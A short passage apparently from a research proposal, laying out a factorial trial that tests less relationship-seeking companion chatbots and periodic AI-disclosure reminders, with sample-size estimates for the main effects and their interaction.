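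A fair comparison would randomise both the chatbot's behaviour and the reminders in the same trial. Some users would get an ordinary companion and others a less relationship-seeking one, and half of each group would see periodic reminders. About 784 people in total would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either intervention, because everyone would count towards both comparisons.

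The trial could also test whether the two measures work better together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that disclosure may do little while the chatbot's behaviour still encourages people to see it as a person. If so, reminders should help more when the chatbot is less relationship-seeking. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in the effect of reminders between the two kinds of chatbot would take about four times as many people, roughly 3,100.
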